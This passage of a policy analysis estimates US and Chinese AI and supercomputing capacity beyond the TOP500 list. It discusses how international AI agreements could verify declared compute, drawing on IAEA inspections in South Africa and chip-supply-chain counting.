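Epoch's figures imply that the world had about 34 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, so either of the first two would give China more than the world total. Only FP16 makes sense, and it also roughly fits the FP16 total for the end of 2024 from the market research company IDC. If that total had kept growing at its 2024 rate, it would have reached about 1,900 EF by September 2026.

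AI chips must supply almost all of the ministry's total. LineShine has an FP16 peak of 11 EF and OceanLight about 6 EF. Tianhe-3 probably has 5 to 6 EF, if its processors are four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64. Together, these three fastest known Chinese supercomputers make up about 0.9% of the ministry's total. Ten million ordinary server processors at 5 TF each would add 50 EF, or 2%. These shares are so small that it makes little difference whether the official meant all computing power or only the intelligent part.

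The 132-fold gap between China's 2,592 EF and the TOP500's 19.57 EF is meaningless as a comparison of computing power. The Chinese figure is in 16-bit arithmetic, while the TOP500's is in 64-bit. The Chinese figure is also almost certainly a sum of theoretical peaks, since nobody could benchmark every data centre in the country. It includes sites of any size, while a machine needs at least 2.857 PF to be on the list. It also doesn't show how many of the installed chips are working, and no outside body has checked it.

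### The two countries in 16-bit arithmetic

Comparing the list with each country's stock of AI chips requires a 16-bit figure for the American machines. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier together reach 39.7 EF on HPL-MxP, and the other American machines on the list have about 2.8 EF on HPL. In the HPL-MxP results that TOP500 publishes, machines with accelerators score between 6.2 times (LUMI in Finland) and 24.4 times (CHIE-4) higher than on HPL. Multiplying the 2.8 EF by those two factors and adding the 39.7 EF gives an American total of 57–108 EF. LineShine reached 72% of its FP16 peak on HPL-MxP. If the American machines were equally efficient, their combined peak would be about 80–150 EF.

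The American chip stock is harder to estimate. ITPro reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents that Tom's Hardware cites grew at that rate for eleven months, it would reach about 35 million. That is close to the 34 million above, but both numbers depend on Epoch's sales estimates. If the five large American companies still own 71% of the world stock, they have about 24 million H100-equivalents, or between 14 and 38 million using Epoch's range of 20 to 53 million for the world total.

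| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Listed machines, FP16 peak | 80–150 EF | 11 EF |
| Chip stock, FP16 peak | about 24,000 EF (14,000–38,000) | 1,900–2,600 EF |
| Listed share of the stock | about 0.5% | 0.4–0.6% |

The American figure covers computing power owned by five companies, wherever it is, while the Chinese figure covers computing power inside China. But the listed share is so small in both cases that no reasonable correction for this difference would bring it much above 1%. On this evidence, the TOP500 provides almost no information about either country's AI capacity.

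### How the ranking of countries changes

By number of systems, China is only seventh, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

China is second by listed Rmax. LineShine, TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A total 2.35 EF, assuming that TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A are still on the list. China's other 15 machines must have at least 2.857 PF each, which brings its total to at least about 2.4 EF. Germany has JUPITER Booster, at 1.0 EF, and some 40 much smaller machines. Those smaller machines would have to average 35 PF for Germany to overtake China, and only 100 machines in the world reach 22.7 PF. Italy's three largest machines total 1.29 EF. Japan's three fastest total 0.72 EF, though Japan has many more systems.

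The American total must be at least 5.9 EF. Eight large machines account for 5.5 EF, and the rest is the least the other 155 could add. The total is probably about 7 EF, because the American machines already totalled 6.5 EF in November 2024 and Lux, Maximus-02 and Discovery 6 have joined the list since.

| Measure | United States | China | United States ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed systems | 163 | 18 | 9.1 |
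| Listed Rmax | about 7 EF | about 2.4 EF | 2.9 |
| Rmax with known unlisted supercomputers | about 7 EF | about 5.5 EF | 1.3 |
| The same, with Colossus added | about 15 EF | about 5.5 EF | 2.7 |
| AI supercomputers in Epoch's 2025 dataset, FP16 | 910 EF | 190 EF | 4.8 |
| AI chips, late 2026, H100-equivalents | about 24 million | about 2.6 million | about 9 |

The third row is the least stable. It adds OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and the three anonymous machines to China's total but nothing to the American one, because there is no lower bound for the NSA's equipment. With the high values and CNIS, China would have 6.9 EF, about the same as the United States. If the rumoured Xingyi is a separate machine with 1.57 EF, China would be ahead, though the allowance for the NSA could then put the United States back in front. It is therefore unclear which government has more 64-bit computing, and a ranking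 based on the list alone makes the answer look far more certain than it is.

The United States is clearly ahead of China in AI chips, by more than any plausible error could explain. Even at the low end of Epoch's range, the five American companies would still have more than five times as many H100-equivalents as China. The experts Reuters (2026) consulted likewise thought LineShine's first place might show China's wish for self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI.

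### Why the known machines are a minimum

Outsiders can estimate the size of OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and Colossus only because a user or an owner published something about them. A machine would not appear in the tables above, however large it was, if neither its users nor its owner published anything about it. The number of known unlisted machines is therefore a lower bound, but the total capacity computed from them is not quite one, because the same machine can appear under two names.

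In November 2025 China had 40 systems on the TOP500, with about 2% of the list's performance. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* calls TaihuLight the only large one among them. Seven months later China had only 30 systems but about 13% of the performance, because the Shenzhen centre had submitted LineShine, which TOP500 calls "a previously unlisted system". LineShine alone accounted for nearly 60% of the list's growth over that period. Its entry gives 2025 as the year of installation, so part of it may already have been in place when the November 2025 list came out.

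Ecologists have a way of estimating how many animals they haven't seen. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second group, and count how many are already marked. If the first group has a animals, the second has b, and m are in both, the population is about

N ≈ (a × b) / m

Research papers describe five Chinese machines that probably exceed 100 PF on HPL: OceanLight, Tianhe-3, LineShine, ORISE and CNIS. China's domestic rankings for 2024 and 2026 include LineShine and at least three other such machines, which are anonymous. Only LineShine is certainly in both groups, which gives an estimated total of 5 × 4 / 1 = 20 machines. If one of the anonymous machines is ORISE, the estimate drops to 10, and if another is CNIS, it drops to about 7.

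So the method gives anything from 7 to 20 depending on who owns three machines, and even that range is doubtful. The formula assumes that appearing in one group doesn't affect a machine's chance of appearing in the other. In China one policy may govern whether a machine appears in either group, and it seems to have let OceanLight's users publish while keeping the machine out of the ranking. There is no good basis for estimating how many machines nobody has seen.

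Recent machines are especially likely to be missing from these estimates. The first press report on OceanLight and the first detailed papers came seven or eight months after its reported HPL run. If that delay is typical, a Chinese machine finished after the spring of 2026 would not yet be in any of them.

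## Checking a state's declared compute when machines are unlisted

Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. Each government would want to know how much computing power the others have, so each would have to declare its own. The agreement would need to define which machines count, set a baseline of what exists when it takes effect, and include ways to cross-check that baseline, such as site visits. The TOP500 can help with the cross-checks, but it can't supply the baseline, since it lists only about 0.5% of the AI capacity of the United States or China.

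### What states would have to declare

Most proposals ask states to declare chips instead of supercomputers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a directory of every "ML chip" and its owner. An ML chip is a specialised accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, with fast links to other chips. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, check their serial numbers and read the logs where each chip records traces of any model it has trained.

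Random checks work because a large training run uses many chips. Suppose a forbidden run used a fraction q of the chips in the directory, and each of those chips kept a log. The chance that s random inspections miss all of them is about

(1 − q)^s

Shavit calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. But if the run took place on chips missing from the directory, inspectors will never find it, however many listed chips they check.

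Later proposals add on-site inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit declared data centres to confirm that their total computing power is below an agreed limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that much of the ideal verification technology does not exist yet, but that physical inspections can often take its place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) also proposes checking building designs for hidden rooms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, has produced a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025).

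*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these four proposals with four others. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, and six would track chip production. Six would allow challenge inspections, which can take place almost anywhere in a country, but only three include inspections of chip factories. The institute's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, while two other proposals would set the ban at 10²⁷.

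Whether a proposal covers a supercomputer depends mainly on the machine's chips. Shavit's framework applies to governments as well as companies, and it covers machines with AI accelerators, including military ones. El Capitan has accelerators, so its owner would have to declare it despite its classified work. LineShine would be exempt because it has only CPUs, even though its speed is public. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude CPUs from their comparison, and they leave open whether CPUs could be used to break an agreement.

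Scientific machines that do have accelerators raise another problem. Shavit acknowledges there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or running a climate model. Until one exists, some chips would have to be exempt from logging. Baker and colleagues would treat implausible explanations, such as a major AI company's claim to spend a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations, as a warning sign. The same claim would be believable from a national supercomputing centre, so this test is weakest for the machines in the TOP500.

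An agreement could avoid the problem of chip types by defining machines by their speed in a stated number format. The 16 H100s in the institute's draft reach about 16 PF in FP16, as much as 34 LineShine nodes. But 3,200 ordinary server processors also reach 16 PF, assuming 5 TF each, so a threshold at that speed would require many companies to declare their web servers. The agreement would also have to specify whether a machine's size is the number of nodes installed or the number that run together. For LineShine, these counts differ by about 4% if its cabinets are full.

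A state should declare its compute site by site. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, illustrates why with missiles. If Russia reports how many missiles it has at each base, inspectors can expose a false report by visiting one base, but if it reports only a national total, they would need to know about many of its bases to contradict it. China's published compute figure of 2,592 EF is a national total, so a visit to a single data centre could not show it to be wrong.

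### South Africa's declaration

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is true, and a complete one, which lists everything it should. They can check correctness by measuring what a state shows them. Completeness is harder to check because they have to look for things the state has not shown them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons are not making any, faced a similar problem in South Africa. South Africa concluded an inspection agreement in September 1991 and declared its nuclear material the next month. The agency's member states had asked it to check that the declaration was complete, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team of inspectors carried out the check.

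The team had to reconstruct fifteen years of production at a pilot plant that had made highly enriched uranium (HEU), the kind that weapons use. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the rarer form of the metal, and leaves behind a large amount of depleted uranium. No uranium-235 disappears in the process, so

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

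If the right-hand side is too small, some of the product may be missing from the declaration. An interviewee in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations about inspections, recalls a case in which the team's sums showed a discrepancy. The plant's staff had carefully measured the enriched product but not the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless even though it contained almost all the material.

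A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that the plant made about 990 kg of HEU with an average enrichment of 68%. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235. If the depleted uranium still contained 0.4%, which is an assumed figure, the plant would have needed

990 kg × (68 − 0.4) / (0.711 − 0.4) ≈ 215,000 kg

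of natural uranium, nearly all of which would have ended up as waste. An error of only 0.02 percentage points in measuring the waste would then hide about 43 kg of uranium-235. A South African weapon core contained about 48 kg.

The team therefore examined other records, which covered electricity use, when each part of the plant had run, and what went in and came out. It found them consistent with each other and with the declared production. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many survived from as far back as the mid-1970s. The South African authorities withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect their suppliers.

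Inspectors also visited every location they asked to see. One was Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert that the air force used as a target range. They asked to go there "on the basis of information received". They saw a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp, took samples, and found no evidence of a nuclear test there. In September 1992 the team reported finding no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

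Six months later South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had dug two test shafts at Vastrap by 1977. The 1992 report doesn't mention the shafts.

South Africa's declaration of its nuclear material seems to have been nearly correct, even though the uranium's history was secret. Workers had melted down the weapons and returned the highly enriched uranium (HEU) to the country's atomic energy corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect, so the declared stock included it. IAEA inspectors re-examined thousands of records, substantially reduced the discrepancy, and concluded in 1993 that the plant's capacity matched the declared amount of HEU. The Belfer Center instead attributes the 1993 result to adding up HEU that South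 Africa had not previously reported, but this conflicts with the IAEA's audit. According to Albright, measurements of thousands of waste drums later raised the declared stock slightly.

The 1992 team checked the inventory and found it credible, but did not learn that it came from a weapons programme. An accurate list of a country's chips could mislead inspectors in the same way, because it would not show what anyone had used them for.

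According to Baker's review of nuclear inspections, the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access to undeclared places. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems, but any violation they missed would remain unknown, and there were only a few known attempts to test these systems.

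### Where chips differ from uranium

Inspectors in South Africa could draw up a balance because uranium-235 doesn't disappear. Inspectors can't do the same for computing, because a chip used last month for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used for weather forecasts, unless it logged its work. By 2023, Shavit notes, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lack the security features that such logs require. Inspectors can also swab surfaces for stray particles of nuclear material, but a data centre leaves no comparable residue once the chips are gone.

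Destroying the machine that trained a model would achieve little, because the model is a file that its owner can copy without anyone noticing. South Africa, by contrast, could melt down its nuclear weapons and return the uranium.

Old chips are easier to deal with than old weapons uranium because a computer soon adds little to a state's total compute, whereas uranium from 1979 is still as dangerous as it was then. All 500 machines on the November 2019 list had a combined HPL speed of 1.65 exaflops, less than LineShine alone. An agreement signed in 2026 could therefore tolerate large errors about machines of that age and concentrate on those built in the last few years.

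The politics also differ. South Africa had already given up its weapons when it invited inspectors in, and it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, which obliged it to accept inspections. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips, are recognised nuclear powers and don't have the same obligation. The US-Soviet treaties limiting missiles are a closer precedent, because under several of them each side reported the number, type and location of its weapons and the other checked the reports with satellites and visits.

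### What a TOP500 entry proves

Submitting results to the TOP500 is voluntary, so an unlisted machine, such as Blue Waters in 2012, is not evidence of cheating. A listing also doesn't show what other machines the owner may have. For example, the Shenzhen centre's submission of LineShine gave inspectors no information about OceanLight or Tianhe-3.

The TOP500 can prove a declaration incomplete only if the state omits a listed machine. A careful government would declare all its listed machines, so this check would catch only mistakes. But states do make mistakes. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very probably tried to build a secret reactor.

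TOP500 entries are more useful for checking correctness, because they usually give an inspector a machine's size and location. At LineShine, an inspector could count the cabinets, compare the total with the roughly 89 implied by the core count, open a few at random, and ask the operators to repeat the HPL run. Most of these checks are no more sophisticated than those of nuclear inspectors, who rely heavily on counting, tape measures and weighing. The repeated run would show only a minimum speed, since an operator who wanted to understate the machine's speed could run it slowly.

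Some TOP500 entries don't give a location. The machines listed under "Service Provider T" and the American machines listed under "Government" have no named owner, so an inspector would have to ask the manufacturer where they went.

Old editions of the TOP500 may be as useful as the latest one. They are a public record going back to 1993, which a government can't destroy. Inspectors could ask what became of each recent entry that has dropped off the list. At most 17 of the 228 Chinese machines on the November 2019 list can still be on the current one, because China now has 18 entries and at least one of them, LineShine, is newer. The owners of the rest should be able to show that they still have the machine, sold it or scrapped it. This would help inspectors test a state's declared baseline, although most of the machines are now too old to matter much.

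The TOP500 is of no use for checking small clusters. Sixteen H100s, the monitoring threshold in the institute's draft, would score about 0.6 PF on HPL, but a machine needs 2.857 PF to enter the list.

### Counting chips as they leave the factory

Inspectors could instead count chips as they leave the factory. This works fairly well for Nvidia because few companies supply the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An inspector could compare TSMC's packaging records with the memory companies' deliveries and Nvidia's reported revenue. To hide a large batch of chips, several companies in different countries would have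 to falsify their records consistently.

Shavit would extend this into a chain of custody, in which each firm that handles a chip is responsible for it until it reaches its final owner, whose name would then go into the directory. The system would start with new chips, so a state would still have to declare the chips it already had.

Even for these chips, the public record has large gaps. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work could identify the owners of all but about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too high to help much, because a million H100s running at 30% of their FP16 peak for 90 days could do about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations, above every proposed training limit. A hidden cluster of that size is very unlikely, but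 the ownership data alone can't rule it out.

Shipment counts work much less well for the LX2, SW26010-Pro and MT-3000, the processors in LineShine, OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Inspectors wouldn't know which factory's records to check for the LX2, because nobody has named its manufacturer. The SW26010-Pro uses old 14-nanometre technology, according to The Next Platform, so its manufacturer doesn't need ASML's most advanced machines. None of the three appears in analysts' published sales estimates for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei Ascend chips. They seem to go to a few state centres, so there may be no revenue to report and no resellers to ask. Outsiders can only add up the processors in published runs and machine descriptions, which leaves out spares and any undisclosed machines.

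Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. But a state could make processors like the LX2 in an existing factory alongside its ordinary products, and inspectors would have to stay on site to notice. Shavit proposes continuous video monitoring of key machines, but this would require the consent of a country whose chipmakers are already under American export controls.

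Counting stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) might be the best way to check a state's declared compute. LineShine alone used about 363,000 stacks. If a Chinese memory factory had delivered many more stacks than the country's declared processors needed, the government would have to explain where the rest went. The test would require declarations for every type of chip that uses HBM, including Huawei's Ascend chips, and inspectors would first have to find the factory.

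### What one supercomputer could train

The risk from an undeclared machine depends on what its owner could train with it. LineShine has an FP16 peak of 11 EF. If it spent 90 days on one training run and reached 30% of that peak, it would perform

11 × 10¹⁸ × 0.3 × 90 days × 86,400 s ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4. LineShine could therefore match GPT-4's training run in about three months, but would complete only about a twentieth of Grok 4's in the same time.

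| Training run | Operations | Time LineShine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the institute's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 3.5 days |
| Next lowest ban | 10²⁵ | 35 days |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 70 days |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 years |
| Highest ban | 10²⁷ | 9.6 years |

The 30% is an assumption. LineShine's HPL-MxP score is 72% of its FP16 peak, but training rarely runs as efficiently as a benchmark. TechRadar described 1.54 EF as its AI training performance, which would be 14% of the peak. At that speed, 90 days would give 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over half of GPT-4's total. The totals at 30% and 14% are both above the two lowest limits and far below the highest.

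The next table applies the same 30% and 90 days to other machines. Its last column shows whether a state would have to declare each machine if the agreement covered only AI accelerators.

| Machine | FP16 peak (EF) | Operations in 90 days | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| El Capitan | about 23 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| LineShine | 11 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
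| OceanLight | 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Probably not |
| Tianhe-3 | 5–6 | 1.2–1.4 × 10²⁵ | Unclear |

El Capitan's peak is an estimate that assumes it is as efficient on HPL-MxP as LineShine. OceanLight's figure is probably too high, because its processors spent much of their time waiting for data when running other programs. Tianhe-3 is unclear because its processors combine general-purpose and accelerator cores on one chip.

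LineShine, OceanLight and Tianhe-3 together could do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, roughly a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A government that wanted to train a leading model in secret would do better to hide some of its AI chips. China has about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of them would have more than twice LineShine's capacity. Undeclared scientific supercomputers are therefore a serious gap only if the agreement sets its limit at about 10²⁵ operations or lower.

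That limit could matter more over time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold. A training run the size of GPT-4's would probably produce a more capable model today than it did in 2023.

### What governments can see

Intelligence agencies may already know much of what is missing from the public record. They have better satellites than researchers do, and they can intercept messages and recruit people who work at a site. The US Commerce Department's 2015 allegation about nuclear weapons work on Chinese machines, for example, could not have come from a TOP500 entry. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimates on open research and accept that agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

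Koopmanschap and Barten say open research can already find sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its sample, it found every facility above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones. They say that this is a single analysis, and that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is actively hiding it.

Supercomputers built from domestic processors would be easier to find than this suggests. LineShine needs roughly four times as much power as H100s with the same FP16 speed, so a 10 MW site with its efficiency would hold the equivalent of only about 2,600 H100s. China's known unlisted flagships are also not physically hidden. OceanLight is at a national centre in Wuxi whose address is public, but outsiders have no official count of the machines inside.

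Satellites can't provide that count, because the same cooling equipment can serve chips of very different speeds. An intelligence agency would need a source inside the building or a stolen document, and it may not want to reveal either. Baker writes that no nuclear treaty obliges agencies to share what they know, and that they do so informally and inconsistently. Other governments may also suspect that a document from a rival's agency is fake. An agency's findings may be enough for its own government to act on, but they don't help a smaller country without its own satellites decide whether to trust the agreement.

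At Vastrap, a tip led inspectors to the right place in the desert, but they left without knowing that it had been a test site. Inspectors following a tip about a computing site would also need to be able to identify the hardware and count it.

People who work at a site could help more. The institute's draft treaty recommends interviews with researchers, technicians and suppliers, sting operations against people who trade in unregistered chips, and protection for whistleblowers. A large data centre needs many researchers, technicians and suppliers. A weapons laboratory also employs many people, but it has vetted them and can prosecute those who talk.

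### Sites that no state will open

Scher and Thiergart's suggestion that physical access can replace missing technology doesn't help where a government refuses access. The United States is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into the rooms where the National Security Agency breaks codes, and China would presumably refuse American inspectors as well. The agency's HPE equipment is in a commercial data centre whose other customers might also object.

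States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that nearly every country has disclosed the location of its nuclear energy facilities. Inspectors at missile sites travelled with escorts, and the host controlled where they went and checked their equipment. But counting missiles reveals little about how a warhead works, whereas a visitor to a codebreaking centre could learn from the type of hardware which codes its owner can attack.

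At a few missile factories, the two countries checked without going inside. Each stationed 30 monitors outside the other's plant, where they watched the perimeter and inspected anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. At a computing site, monitors would inspect what goes in. They would have to check every lorry, because a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. They would still know nothing about machines that arrived before they did.

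Inspectors might fill that gap by counting a new machine while it runs on an unclassified network, as El Capitan did at Livermore before moving to secret work. Monitors at the gate could then watch for additions. This would work only for machines that a state admits to building.

Governments could also agree to leave some sites closed and limit the electricity each one uses. At about 1 kW per H100, the limit needed to prevent a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would be

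10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 90 × 86,400 s) ≈ 4,300 H100s, or about 4.3 MW

El Capitan uses about 30 MW. To keep it running on classified work, the United States would have to open it to inspectors or persuade the other parties to accept a limit about seven times higher.
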